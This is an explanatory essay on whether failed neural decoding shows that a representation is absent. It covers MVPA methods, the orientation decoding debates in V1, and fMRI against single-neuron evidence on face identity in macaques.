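# Failed decoding in neuroscience and inferring that a representation is absent

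## What does a decoder measure, and what would count as a representation?

Neural decoding means predicting what a person or animal was seeing, remembering or doing from brain activity recorded at the time. The statistical model that makes the prediction is called a decoder. It is usually a classifier, which assigns one of a few labels, such as "face" or "house", to each stretch of activity. If the labels are right more often than chance, the recorded activity must differ systematically between faces and houses. If they are not, the researchers have a null result, and some conclude that the part of the brain they recorded does not represent the difference.

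One such conclusion concerns the parahippocampal place area, a patch of cortex that responds strongly to pictures of scenes. Kravitz, Peng and Baker could decode a scene's spatial layout from this area but not its semantic content, roughly what kind of place it showed, and they argued that the area represents layout and not meaning. In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) cite this as one of many cases in which researchers treated a failure to decode as evidence about what an area does not code for. They grant that the result gives the conclusion some support, but they object that neurons in the area might signal semantic content in a way the recording method cannot pick up.

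According to *MVPA-Light*, a paper on an analysis toolbox, developers of brain–computer interfaces have used classifiers of this kind since at least the 1980s, but cognitive neuroscientists adopted them widely only in the late 2000s, under the name multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA). Researchers later applied the same procedure to artificial neural networks, training classifiers on a network's internal activations, and called it probing. When a probe fails, researchers may conclude that the network does not represent the thing in question, just as they may draw that conclusion about a brain when a decoder fails.

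### What the recordings contain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygenation, which changes over seconds as nearby neurons become more or less active. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, blocks typically two or three millimetres across, and returns one number for each voxel at each scan. That number combines the signals of a large number of neurons, so the signals from two groups of cells that respond to opposite things can cancel out within a voxel.

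Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses magnetic sensors just outside the head. Both track brain activity millisecond by millisecond, but their signals arise from the coordinated activity of millions of neurons. Single-neuron recording uses an electrode in the brain tissue to detect the firing of individual cells. It requires surgery, so most of the data come from animals, and it reaches only a small sample of the cells in an area.

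No one knows in advance which feature of neural activity the brain relies on. De-Wit and colleagues list several candidates, including the pattern of firing across a population, the timing of the first spikes after a stimulus, the phase of ongoing activity and synchrony between cells. Every recording method captures some of these features and misses others, and a decoder can use only the features that were captured.

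### A decoding analysis step by step

Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) made pattern analysis popular with *Distributed and overlapping representations of faces and objects in ventral temporal cortex*, a study of object recognition. They scanned six people with fMRI while showing them photographs of faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes and bottles, as well as scrambled nonsense images. They proposed that every category evokes its own pattern across a wide stretch of the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the temporal lobe, and that weak responses are as much a part of the pattern as strong ones. On another view, this cortex contains a small number of specialised areas, of which the best known is the fusiform face area, which responds more strongly to faces than to other things.

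Averaging across a region can hide its response to faces, because the average does not change if faces raise the response in half the voxels and lower it by the same amount in the other half. The researchers therefore kept the voxels separate. Each person completed twelve runs, and each run included one 24-second block of every category. For every voxel, the researchers estimated the response to each category twice, once from the odd-numbered runs and once from the even-numbered runs. They then selected the ventral temporal voxels whose responses differed significantly between categories, about 23 cubic centimetres per person on average, and subtracted each voxel's mean response across all categories from its response to each one.

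Each category now had two patterns, one from the odd runs and one from the even runs, and each pattern was a list of numbers, one per voxel. If chairs evoke a reproducible pattern, the odd-run pattern for chairs should correlate more strongly with the even-run pattern for chairs than with the one for shoes. Each comparison that came out this way counted as a correct identification. If the patterns carried no information about category, 50% of the comparisons would be correct by chance. Haxby and colleagues found 96% correct overall, with no errors for faces, houses or scrambled images.

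That figure could still have come from the specialised areas alone, so the researchers repeated every comparison without the voxels that had responded most strongly to either of the two categories. For faces against houses, for example, they dropped every voxel in which faces or houses had produced the largest response in either half of the data. This removed the voxels that make the fusiform face area stand out, though not the area as an outlined region. Overall accuracy fell only to 94%, and the identification of faces stayed at 100%. Blurring could in principle have spread the strong responses into neighbouring voxels, so the researchers also dropped all adjacent voxels. That removed 58% of the voxels on average and left accuracy at 92%.

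The reverse test gave a similar result. Patterns in only the voxels that responded most to faces, a region of about three cubic centimetres, identified the category in 83% of comparisons, and every category except shoes was above chance. Simple image properties such as brightness are also unlikely to explain the results, because in older data, patterns evoked by photographs matched those evoked by line drawings of the same category in 96% of comparisons, again with the most responsive voxels excluded. The study did not test whether patterns distinguish one individual face from another.

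In 2001, Haxby and colleagues concluded that faces and objects have widely distributed and overlapping representations. Their data establish that response patterns differ between categories well outside the most responsive voxels, but are weaker evidence about how the code is organised. In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell trained a neural network model on six categories of photographs and ran pattern analyses on its object-encoding layer. The results were consistent with both the 2001 study and a later fMRI study by Spiridon and Kanwisher that contradicted it. If one layer of one model can fit both studies, their disagreement need not reflect two different ways of coding objects.

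Haxby and colleagues compared correlations and trained no classifier. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, treat this as the simplest form of pattern classification. The more common form since then uses a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the measured activities,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_P x_P,

where x₁ to x_P are the responses of the P voxels and w₁ to w_P are the weights. A score above some threshold gets one label and a score below it gets the other. In geometric terms, every pattern is a point in a space with one dimension per voxel, and the weights and threshold define a flat boundary through that space.

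The weights come from the data. With more voxels than training patterns, some set of weights will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on the data that set the weights therefore means very little, and researchers test the classifier on data they held back. *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)*, a paper on another software package, reanalyses the 2001 data in this way, with one pattern per category per run, or 96 for each person. The reanalysis trained a classifier on eleven runs, tested it on the twelfth, and repeated the procedure until every run had served as the test. The classifier was a support vector machine, which places the boundary to leave the widest possible margin between the two groups.

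Finally, researchers test whether the decoder's accuracy on the held-back data is reliably higher than chance, which is 50% for two equally frequent categories and 12.5% for eight. If it is, they can reject the hypothesis that the patterns contain no information about the categories. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, count it as an advantage that mistaken assumptions in the decoder, for instance about the shape of the noise, only lower its accuracy. Such mistakes can make the decoder miss information that is present, so they make a failure hard to interpret without undermining a success.

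A decoder's accuracy also depends on how the channels work in combination. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe two voxels that share noise, where only one responds differently to two stimuli. The best linear classifier gives the uninformative voxel a substantial negative weight, because subtracting its signal cancels the noise in the other voxel. A large weight therefore does not show that a voxel carries information about the stimulus.

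### Present, linearly available, used

When researchers write that an area represents faces, they may mean any of three things. The least demanding is that the information is present: activity differs statistically between conditions, whether or not anything in the brain reads the difference. The standard measure is the mutual information between the stimulus s and the response r,

I(s; r) = Σₛ ∫ p(s, r) log [ p(s, r) / (p(s) p(r)) ] dr,

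which is zero if the two are statistically independent and positive otherwise. Presence comes cheap. A particular photograph of a cat and a particular photograph of a dog evoke different activity in the retina, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas note, so a decoder could tell them apart there. Few people would say on that account that the retina represents cats and dogs.

A stronger claim is that the information is linearly available, meaning that a weighted sum of the activities is enough to separate the conditions. Neuroscientists care about this operation because a single neuron could plausibly perform it on its inputs, as Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) explain in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*. One downstream cell could therefore read out linearly available information in one step, provided that it receives enough of the pattern. Many authors call such information "explicit".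 The categories of cat and dog are not explicit in the retina. Across many photographs, the retinal patterns for the two categories are so entangled that a linear boundary fitted to some cats and dogs should not carry over to new ones. The retina still contains the information, since the rest of the visual system gets its input from there.

Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen also describe a more abstract case, in which two stimuli evoke the same pattern on average but responses to one vary more from trial to trial. Any weighted sum of a pattern's values has the same average for both stimuli, so they class the difference as inaccessible to linear decoding. A readout sensitive to how far a pattern lies from their shared average could still detect the difference.

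The most demanding claim is that the information is used, meaning that it affects later processing or behaviour because of what it is about. This sense is closest to the definition adopted by Ritchie and colleagues, for whom a representation is an internal state of a system that carries information and plays a functional role in the system on the basis of that information. They offer this as a lightweight notion that fits how neuroscientists already talk. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen likewise require that downstream neurons use the information in a way that contributes to behaviour. They add that experimenters can test this by manipulating the activity, which a decoding analysis does not do, and observing how the animal or person then behaves.

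de-Wit and colleagues arrive at the same demand from the theory of communication. In Claude Shannon's formulation a signal passes from a transmitter through a channel to a receiver, and they argue that nothing counts as information until one has specified the receiver. Take a thermostat, in which a temperature gauge sends current along a wire to a heater. In one design the heater is on for as long as current flows. In another, each pulse of current switches it from on to off or back again, so the same pulse has opposite effects depending on the heater's state. Someone who measured only the current could not tell which design was in front of them. The wire may also grow slightly warm when current flows, and an engineer could use that warmth to work out whether the room was cold, although the heater does not respond to it.

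On this argument, most decoding studies have the wrong receiver, because the experimenter reads the activity when the question is what the rest of the cortex can extract from it. de-Wit and colleagues call what the experimenter finds "potential information" and what the brain uses "actual information". Their clearest example is the map of visual space in the primary visual cortex, where neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points on the retina. An experimenter can see from the map where an object lies, but it is far from obvious how a distant neuron could register that two cells sit side by side. Researchers can reconstruct this map in DF, a brain-damaged patient, yet she is severely impaired in judging where objects are in relation to one another.

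A decoder can fail because it lacks something the intended receiver has. For example, a sender can encrypt a message by combining each bit with a random bit from a key shared only with the receiver. Without the key, the transmission is statistically just noise and has no mutual information with the message, but the transmission and key together determine the message. A code in the timing of spikes relative to a rhythm elsewhere in the brain could work somewhat like this. A decoder with access to the spikes but not the rhythm might then stay at chance, however well it was designed.

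Information that the brain uses must be present somewhere in its activity, and so must information that is linearly available. But neither use nor linear availability implies the other, because the brain may ignore distinctions that a weighted sum of voxels can recover and use others that it can't. A successful linear decoder shows that information is present and linearly available in the recorded channels. Ritchie and colleagues reject the further inference that decodability is strong evidence about what the brain represents, which they call the decoder's dictum.

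A decoding failure shows that a particular classifier, given particular channels and a limited number of trials, did not reliably separate the conditions. This bears most directly on whether the information was linearly available in those recordings, whereas claims of absence are usually about whether the brain uses the information or whether the neurons themselves carry it. Ritchie and colleagues are right that non-significant decoding does not entail the absence of information, but it can still be evidence of absence. The remaining question is whether a null result counts against linear availability, presence in the neurons, or use by the brain, and how strongly.

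## Does successful decoding show that the brain uses what was decoded?

If a successful decoder makes it more likely that the brain uses some information, then a failed one must make it less likely, at least slightly. The value of a failure as evidence about use therefore depends partly on how good a guide success is. According to the decoder's dictum, it is a very good one. Papers that rely on the dictum seldom spell out the reasoning behind it, so Ritchie and colleagues reconstructed the argument from the writings of decoding researchers. It has four premises:

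1. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart from patterns of activity, the patterns contain information about the conditions.
2. If the joint activity of many neurons encodes something, there must be some way to decode it. Otherwise it would not be a code.
3. A state of the brain represents whatever reliably causes it, provided that the information is in a format the rest of the system can use.
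4. Linear classifiers work enough like the brain's own readout to stand in for it.

The conclusion is that the activity probably represents anything a linear classifier can decode from it. The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Without it, successful decoding shows that the information is present, but not that it is in a format the brain can use.

Researchers would reject the same argument for nonlinear classifiers. Kamitani and Tong warned in 2005 that flexible methods may reflect the tuning of the algorithm rather than of anything in the brain. Others have pointed out that a powerful enough nonlinear classifier could extract almost any feature from a region, including features that the brain could not extract. The dictum therefore depends on linear classifiers being conservative, but Ritchie and colleagues argue that they are "informationally greedy", because a linear classifier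 will use any difference that a weighted sum can pick up, whatever its origin. This is true even if the classifier is simple enough for a neuron to implement.

The difference a classifier detects may have little to do with the content that interests the researchers. Suppose some participants find one task harder and others find the other harder. The difficulty averages out across the group, but a classifier trained separately on each person can still tell the tasks apart by how hard that person is working. *fMRI*, a column by Neuroskeptic in *Discover* magazine, describes a case reported by Todd, Nystrom and Cohen in 2013. They could use activity in several brain areas to decode which of two equally difficult tasks people were doing, but the effect disappeared once they controlled for each person's reaction times.

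### Orientation in the primary visual cortex

The primary visual cortex (V1) should be the easiest place to defend the dictum, because physiologists already know a good deal about its code. Many of its neurons respond to edges and stripes at a particular orientation, and neurons that respond to the same orientation sit together in columns less than a millimetre wide. In 2005 Kamitani and Tong showed that a linear classifier could identify the orientation of a striped pattern, or grating, from fMRI activity in a viewer's V1. The same year, Haynes and Rees predicted the orientation of gratings that their participants could not see.

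These results were surprising because fMRI voxels are much wider than the columns. Kamitani and Tong used voxels three millimetres across. According to *Shared computational principles for mouse superior colliculus and primate population orientation selectivity*, even a 2.5-millimetre voxel contains around 25 columns with a range of preferences, so most of the orientation signal should cancel out. V1 certainly represents orientation, but researchers dispute what the classifiers were detecting.

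One explanation is uneven sampling. The columns do not line up with the voxel grid, so one voxel may happen to contain slightly more columns that prefer vertical stripes and its neighbour slightly more that prefer horizontal ones. Each bias is tiny, but a classifier can combine many of them. If this is right, pattern analysis can detect codes finer than a voxel, and that prospect attracted researchers far outside the study of vision to the method.

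Other researchers attribute the decoding to a map on a much larger scale. Many V1 voxels respond slightly more to radial orientations, those that point towards the centre of gaze. *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* gives the example of a grating tilted to the left, which is roughly radial in the upper left and lower right of the visual field. This grating drives the parts of V1 that correspond to those two quarters more strongly than the parts that correspond to the other two, and a grating tilted to the right does the opposite. A classifier could distinguish the two gratings from this broad difference without any information about the columns.

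Carlson then suggested, based on simulations published in 2014, that the radial preference might come from the edges of the stimulus. Experimenters usually show gratings inside a ring or disc. An endless grating contains a single orientation, but where the contrast changes, as at the border of a disc, the image also contains energy at other orientations and stripe widths. The amount depends on the angle between the stripes and the border. A neuron whose receptive field straddles the border can therefore respond differently to vertical and horizontal gratings even if it has no orientation preference.

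Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018), in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, tested this idea, which they call vignetting. They summed the responses of a computer model of V1 over all orientations, so that the simulated voxels had no orientation tuning of their own. These voxels still showed a radial preference when the input was a grating inside a ring, and the model predicted that a different frame would reverse the preference. In the scanner, people viewed the same gratings through either a pattern of concentric rings or a pattern of wedges, and the voxels' preferred orientations shifted by 90 degrees between the two.

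The researchers also trained a classifier on responses to one frame and tested it on responses to the other. Its accuracy fell below chance, so its errors were systematic. When they shifted the orientation labels for one frame by 90 degrees, accuracy rose almost to the level of a classifier trained and tested on the same frame. The classifier had learned a pattern of activity that depended on the stripes' orientation relative to the frame. Anyone who tested it with only one frame would have mistaken this pattern for a readout of orientation.

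Vignetting may not account for all orientation decoding. The model's predictions for individual voxels correlated only weakly with the measured preferences, at 0.26 for one frame and 0.20 for the other. A reviewer of *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* asked whether correlations like these justified calling vignetting a primary source of the large-scale preference. The authors pointed to several sources of noise in the comparison, and they did not rule out other orientation signals in their data. Other groups have reported decoding orientation from parts of V1 away from the edge of the stimulus.

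Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022), in *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, looked for orientation tuning that vignetting could not explain. They used high-field fMRI data from eight people, each of whom viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of natural scenes. For every voxel, they fitted one model that ignored orientation and another that included it. Each model explained only about 3% of the variance in new data on average. The simpler model did slightly better in the typical voxel, probably because the fuller model had 57 parameters rather than 8 and overfitted noisy voxels. Including orientation helped more where the signal was cleaner. After they removed everything the simpler model could explain, a large-scale orientation map with a mostly radial layout remained.

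V1 therefore seems to have a large-scale orientation map of its own. Roth, Kay and Merriam used no pattern classification, and they state that their study does not directly address whether classifiers rely on that map. They think fMRI signals probably mix large and small scales in proportions that vary with voxel size, the stimulus and the distance to veins.

Smaller voxels have not resolved the matter either. Haenelt, Chaimow and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding of columnar-level organization across cortical depth using BOLD- and CBV-fMRI*, scanned five people with voxels of 0.8 millimetres. They studied a different set of columns in V1, about a millimetre wide, which receive input mainly from one eye or the other. With each of three imaging techniques, they could decode which eye they had stimulated. Two of the techniques should be less sensitive to large blood vessels, but the way the information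 varied with cortical depth showed that these vessels had affected the signal in all three. Veins pool blood from many columns, so they can carry a blurred version of the columnar pattern to places where the neurons respond differently. Haenelt and colleagues still describe the spatial scale of the information behind fMRI decoding as unknown.

V1 is one of the best-understood areas of the cortex. After two decades of work, researchers agree that V1 represents orientation and that they can decode orientation from it, but they don't agree on how the decoding depends on that representation. In less familiar areas, they usually have no independent knowledge of the code to check the classifier against.

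### Linear readout as a stand-in

Defenders of linear decoding can reply that its limits are useful, because a downstream neuron could compute the same weighted sum. Kriegeskorte and Douglas therefore take a linear decoder's success as a clue to the information's format as well as its presence, but they do not claim it shows that the brain uses the information.

This defence is stronger for recordings from neurons than for fMRI, because neurons can add up input from other neurons but don't receive input from voxels. When a voxel's signal depends partly on a nearby vein, or on how many columns of each kind lie within it, a weighted sum of voxels may not correspond to anything a neuron could compute from its inputs.

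Kriegeskorte and Douglas also recommend testing a decoder on cases that differ from its training data, such as artificial images that contain only some of the features of cats and dogs. Such tests narrow down what the decoder could be relying on. The change of frame in the V1 experiment was a test of this kind, and it showed that the decoder depended on the frame, which could not be seen from ordinary held-back trials. If the decoder had kept working when the frame changed, that would have been much better evidence of a code for orientation itself.

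Even good generalisation does not establish the format of the neural code. When a model based on a list of stimulus features predicts brain activity for new stimuli, researchers often conclude that the brain encodes those features. In *Practices and pitfalls in inferring neural representations*, Popov, Ostarek and Tenison (2018) challenged this inference with simulations in which the conclusion was false by design.

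In one of them, the stimuli were the numbers from 0 to 99,999. The five decimal digits of each number served as its features, and the 17 digits of the same number in binary stood in for activity in 17 voxels. A linear regression fitted to 90% of the numbers predicted each binary digit from the decimal digits. For each of the remaining 10,000 numbers, the researchers ranked the true binary patterns of all 10,000 by their similarity to the predicted pattern. On average, the correct pattern ranked above about 70% of the candidates, compared with the 50% expected from useless predictions.

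The method works because the two notations are systematically related. For example, the leading binary digit is 1 for every number from 65,536 upwards, so a 1 in that position goes with a high first decimal digit. But the simulated voxels contained no decimal digits. Similarly, a model based on how strongly a word is associated with colour, sound or movement might predict activity in an area that encodes something else about the word, such as which words it tends to appear with. Successful prediction rules out an arbitrary relation between the features and the code, but it does not show that they are the same.

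### Links to behaviour

Behaviour offers a further check, because what a person does must depend on information that the brain has read out. Ritchie and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which Williams, Dang and Kanwisher scanned people as they judged the shapes of objects. The researchers could decode shape category from both retinotopic cortex, the early visual areas laid out as maps of the visual field, and the lateral occipital cortex, a later area that responds to objects. In the lateral occipital cortex, they could decode the category only on trials that participants answered correctly. Decoding from retinotopic cortex did not differ in this way between correct and incorrect trials.

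Williams and colleagues concluded that only some of the patterns they could decode feed into performance. The result for the lateral occipital cortex fits that conclusion well, although a lapse of attention could in principle cause both the weaker pattern and the mistake. The result for retinotopic cortex is harder to interpret, because later visual areas get most of their input from early ones, so some information in retinotopic cortex must contribute to judgements of shape. A more cautious reading is that mistakes arose after that stage, or that the decodable pattern there was not the part of the signal that later areas use.

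A decoder can also outperform the animal. Stringer and colleagues (2021) recorded from very many neurons in the visual cortex of mice, and their decoder could distinguish orientations far closer together than those mice can tell apart in behavioural tests. Much of the precision in the cortex evidently does not affect the animal's choices.

Ritchie and colleagues doubt that a correlation with behaviour is enough to show that the brain uses the decoded information, because an area may carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses elsewhere. For example, expectations change activity in V1, and the changes predict how well people perform, but this may show only that early processing affects later stages. They therefore ask for a psychological model that explains how the layout of the activity patterns produces the behaviour.

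Their main example comes from signal detection theory, in which an observer compares internal evidence with a criterion and responds more slowly when the two are close. A linear classifier has the same structure, with its score as the evidence and its threshold as the criterion. The distance of a pattern from its boundary is

d = |score − threshold| / √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_P²),

where w₁ to w_P are the classifier's weights. If people sort objects by something like this comparison, patterns far from the boundary should go with fast responses. Carlson, Ritchie and their colleagues found this relation in one study with fMRI and another with MEG. The classifier had no access to reaction times during training, so the result does not follow simply from its having separated the categories.

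Ritchie and colleagues say that such findings suggest a direction for research but do not settle what the activity represents. The findings are better evidence than accuracy alone because they test how the patterns are arranged, not only whether a boundary can divide them. But they are still correlational. An area that received a copy of the information used for the decision and passed it to no other area could show the same relation between distance from the boundary and reaction time.

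### Overlapping categories

Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, go further and doubt that decoding can identify the content of a representation even when the brain does use the activity. They imagine a neuroscientist who trains a classifier to separate living from non-living things, using pictures in which all the living things happen to be small and all the non-living things large. A colleague who found the same data without the labels could sort the pictures by size and get exactly the same accuracy from the same patterns, so the classifier's output doesn't favour either description.

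Gessell and colleagues agree that researchers should try to remedy this with a new experiment using large animals and small objects, but they argue that some further category could always overlap with the one under study. As a real example, they cite the region where Haxby and colleagues decoded bottles and other objects. Konkle and Oliva later found that patterns in the same part of the cortex vary with whether an object is bigger or smaller than a person, so a pattern for bottles might be a pattern for things of a certain size.

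The same ambiguity makes it unclear what counts as a mistake. On many philosophical accounts, a representation must be capable of being wrong, as when someone takes a distant cat for a dog. If the classifier in the imagined study puts a cow with the non-living things, it is wrong under one set of labels, but under the other it has correctly put the cow with the large things. A reviewer suggested using trials on which participants make errors. Gessell and colleagues reply that researchers rarely know why a person erred, since the person may have been confused, tired or pressed the wrong button by accident. The same problem applies to the incorrect trials in the shape experiment.

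Gessell and colleagues conclude that pattern analysis alone cannot give conclusive evidence of representation. In that form the claim is hard to dispute, but very little in science is conclusive by itself. An experiment that separates an object's size from whether it is alive still makes one interpretation more likely than the other, even if further possibilities remain. Gessell and colleagues concede that versions of their objections apply to almost any neuroimaging technique. They expect that good evidence will need interventions on the brain, such as electrical stimulation, and better theory about what the activity is for.

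### Low accuracy and absence

Ritchie and colleagues use motion perception to challenge a comparative version of the dictum, on which the region with the highest decoding accuracy is the one that represents the information. V5/MT+ specialises in motion, and most of its cells encode the direction of motion. Fewer than half of the neurons in V1 are sensitive to motion, and V1 has no columns for direction. Yet when Seymour and colleagues decoded motion from fMRI in 2009, accuracy was 86% in V1 and only 65% in V5/MT+.

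Wang and colleagues later offered an explanation. Voxels in V1 and its neighbours V2 and V3 have a response bias related to the direction of motion that voxels in V5/MT+ lack. The classifier did better in V1 because of how the signal is distributed across voxels there, not because V1 contributes more to the perception of motion. Seymour and colleagues drew no strong conclusion from the difference, since the two areas might differ in their underlying layout.

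Anyone who ranks regions by decoding accuracy must also treat low accuracy as a sign that a region represents the information weakly, and chance accuracy as a sign that it does not represent it at all. For motion, this would count against V5/MT+, the area that specialises in it. With a slightly weaker signal or fewer trials, the result there could have been null, and the ranking would then have supported the false claim that V5/MT+ does not represent motion. Ritchie and colleagues point to a real failure of this kind in macaques, where fMRI decoding missed a code for face identity that single-neuron recordings had found.

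Significance thresholds make such comparisons even less reliable. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* reports fMRI decoding of orientation in two macaques, area by area. In one animal, accuracy was 60.0% in V2, 57.5% in V3 and 59.4% in V4, three successive visual areas. The results were significant for V2 and V4 but narrowly missed significance for V3 (p = 0.06). Accuracy in V3 was at most 2.5 percentage points lower than in its neighbours, while accuracy in each area varied by more than six points between rounds of testing. These figures give no good reason to think that V3 lacks information about orientation that V2 and V4 have.

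Chance performance can be ambiguous even when a classifier works well on the categories it was trained on. Gessell and colleagues describe a classifier that separates cats from dogs by how friendly or aloof they are. It would perform at chance on a rabbit that is equally friendly and aloof, although rabbits have a lot in common with both cats and dogs. A teddy bear halfway along the same scale would give the same result. In a memory study, chance performance might likewise mean that the person recalled both of two possible items or neither. Many researchers now add a neutral category for comparison, which helps to distinguish these cases but does not show which features separate the neutral category from the others.

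Linear classifiers can exploit almost any difference between conditions, so with clean data and enough trials, a failure to decode is good evidence that the measured voxels contain no sizeable linear difference. But V5/MT+ shows that an area can specialise in a property that is only faintly detectable in its voxels. The second premise of the dictum does not rule this out, because it requires only that a population code be decodable in some way, not that a linear classifier be able to decode it from voxels.

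## Why can decoding fail when the information is there?

Researchers sometimes know from single-neuron recordings that a brain area carries a piece of information before anyone tries to decode it with fMRI. If the fMRI decoder then fails, the information's absence cannot be the reason, and they can look for the real one. Researchers have made this comparison for faces in macaques, and Ritchie and colleagues cite this case against the decoder's dictum.

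### Face identity in the macaque

Macaques have six patches of cortex in each hemisphere that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. In *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System*, Freiwald and Tsao (2010) recorded from neurons in several of these patches and found that their responses change from back to front. In the two middle patches, ML and MF, neurons mostly distinguish the angle of the head. Neurons in AL, further forward, tend to respond alike to mirror-image views, such as the left and right profiles. In AM, the most anterior patch, many neurons respond to particular people from almost any angle. In *Intelligent Information Loss*, Meyers and colleagues (2015) later trained decoders on neurons from the same patches and also found that, towards the front, information about identity that holds across poses increases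 and information about head orientation decreases.

Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, tested how much of this information fMRI could recover. They applied pattern analysis to both single-unit recordings and fMRI data, using photographs of five men from five viewpoints. Neuroskeptic, in *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?*, reports that four monkeys had their neurons recorded and five were scanned, but only one monkey had both. Viewpoint was readily decodable from fMRI in all the face patches, which agreed with the single-unit results. Identity was not, although neurons in the anterior patches represented it very strongly. Dubois and colleagues found the mismatch most striking in patch AL, where neurons encode both viewpoint and identity.

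Dubois's doctoral thesis, *Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI* (2013), describes an earlier version of the experiment in more detail. That version used pictures of four men instead of five, and two monkeys were scanned. The neuronal data came from three other animals and consisted of recordings from 68 neurons in ML and MF, 105 in AL and 159 in AM. Dubois measured each neuron's firing rate from 50 to 200 milliseconds after a picture appeared. He trained a linear support vector machine on two presentations of every picture and tested it on a third. With the full set of 25 people and eight viewpoints, he could decode both viewpoint and identity in every patch, and accuracy for identity rose from the middle patches to AM. With only the 20 pictures from the scanning experiment, he could decode the man's identity almost perfectly from the AM neurons.

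The scanning conditions were better than in most human studies. The voxels were one millimetre across, and an iron-oxide contrast agent roughly tripled the contrast-to-noise ratio. Each picture was shown in 24-second blocks, and ten runs gave five blocks per picture, or 100 blocks per monkey. Dubois used the same type of classifier as for the neurons, and it identified the viewpoint above chance in all three patches in both monkeys.

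The fMRI and neuronal decoders also made similar mistakes. A confusion matrix counts how often a decoder gives each possible answer to each stimulus, so it shows which views the decoder mixes up. In the middle patches and in AL, the two decoders' matrices for viewpoint correlated at 0.71 to 0.79. Both decoders confused left and right profiles in AL. The correlation was weaker in AM, at 0.58 in one monkey and 0.35 in the other, and the second was not statistically significant.

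The fMRI decoder found no significant identity information in AM. In the middle patches and AL of one monkey, it did well on one of the four men, but Dubois attributes this to that man's photographs being noticeably brighter than the others. Enlarging or shrinking the patches and selecting voxels in other ways did not recover the missing information. A shortage of data alone cannot explain why the decoder succeeded for viewpoint and failed for identity, because it had 25 blocks for each man and only 20 for each viewpoint.

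In a second analysis, which did not depend on a classifier's accuracy, Dubois computed how different the responses to each pair of pictures were, first in the neurons and then in the voxels. The two sets of differences correlated. The correlation hardly changed when he shuffled the identity labels but kept the viewpoints, and it fell to chance when he shuffled the viewpoints. The information common to both kinds of recording was therefore almost entirely about viewpoint.

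The failure to decode identity is informative because the same method succeeded with viewpoint. Viewpoint served as a positive control, a test of the method on a case where researchers know that the representation is present. With only the identity result, someone could have blamed poor scans, inattentive monkeys or a mistake in the analysis, but all of these would have affected viewpoint as well.

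The comparison has some weaknesses. Most of the neurons came from animals that were not scanned, although Dubois also had 28 AM neurons from one of the scanned monkeys, and these carried information about both viewpoint and identity. The experimenters could record only two or three neurons at once, so each "population" combines cells from many sessions. The neuronal classifier was trained and tested on responses to the same photographs, so it could have partly learned individual pictures. This last point matters less because Meyers and colleagues found evidence that identity information in these patches carries over to new poses.

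### Scattered and clustered neurons

One of the three explanations Dubois considered was noise in the fMRI signal, which is often greater towards the front of the temporal lobe, where identity coding is strongest. But the signal in one monkey's AM was about as clean as in the other monkey's more posterior patches, where viewpoint could be decoded. Noise also could not explain why viewpoint but not identity could be decoded in AL, since both analyses used the same voxels.

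Another possibility is that the identity code is sparse, with only a few neurons responding strongly to any one face. A few active cells may change blood oxygenation too little for the scanner to detect. The neurons did respond more sparsely in AM than in the middle patches. In AL, however, the code for viewpoint was slightly sparser than the code for identity, yet fMRI could decode viewpoint but not identity.

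The remaining explanation is clustering. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao compared the preferences of neurons less than a millimetre apart. In the middle patches and AL, neighbours tended to prefer the same viewpoints, but their preferences for individual people agreed no more than expected by chance. A voxel in AL could therefore contain many cells that favour profiles and few that favour frontal views, but similar numbers of cells for each person. They conclude that fMRI pattern analysis cannot decode the weakly clustered responses that encode human faces in the macaque brain.

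A toy model with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a voxel contains N neurons, and each neuron's activity changes by +1 or −1 when one face replaces another. The neurons are divided into groups of k neighbours that share a sign, and an independent coin toss determines each group's sign. The scanner records the average over the voxel.

The voxel contains N/k groups, and each adds +k or −k to the total. The variances of independent contributions add up, so the total has variance (N/k) × k² = Nk and a typical size of √(Nk). Dividing by N gives the typical difference between the two faces in the voxel's signal:

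√(Nk) / N = √(k/N).

Now suppose that there are V voxels, each with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ on every trial. An ideal classifier, one that knows the true difference in each voxel, has an accuracy of

Φ( √V × √(k/N) / (2σ) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table gives the results for 100,000 neurons per voxel, 200 voxels and noise of 0.1. The last column is for a classifier that must estimate the differences from 25 trials of each face and uses its estimates as weights.

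| Neurons per group (k) | Typical voxel difference | Ideal classifier | Classifier trained on 25 trials per face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 59% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.010 | 76% | 59% |
| 100 | 0.032 | 99% | 95% |

The three cases differ only in how the neurons are arranged. Every neuron distinguishes the two faces in all of them, so a decoder with access to individual cells would do equally well. With no clustering, the trained classifier is one percentage point above chance, and distinguishing that reliably from guessing would take more than ten thousand test trials. Information can also be decoded from 159 neurons but not from tens of voxels, each containing a vast number of cells, because the electrode keeps each cell's response separate and opposite preferences cannot cancel.

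Smaller voxels may not help. Halving the voxels' width produces eight times as many voxels, each with an eighth of the neurons, and the typical difference grows √8-fold. If the noise per voxel grows eightfold, as it does when most of it comes from the scanner's electronics and random thermal motion, the ideal classifier performs no better. A trained classifier performs worse, because it has eight times as many weights to estimate from the same trials.

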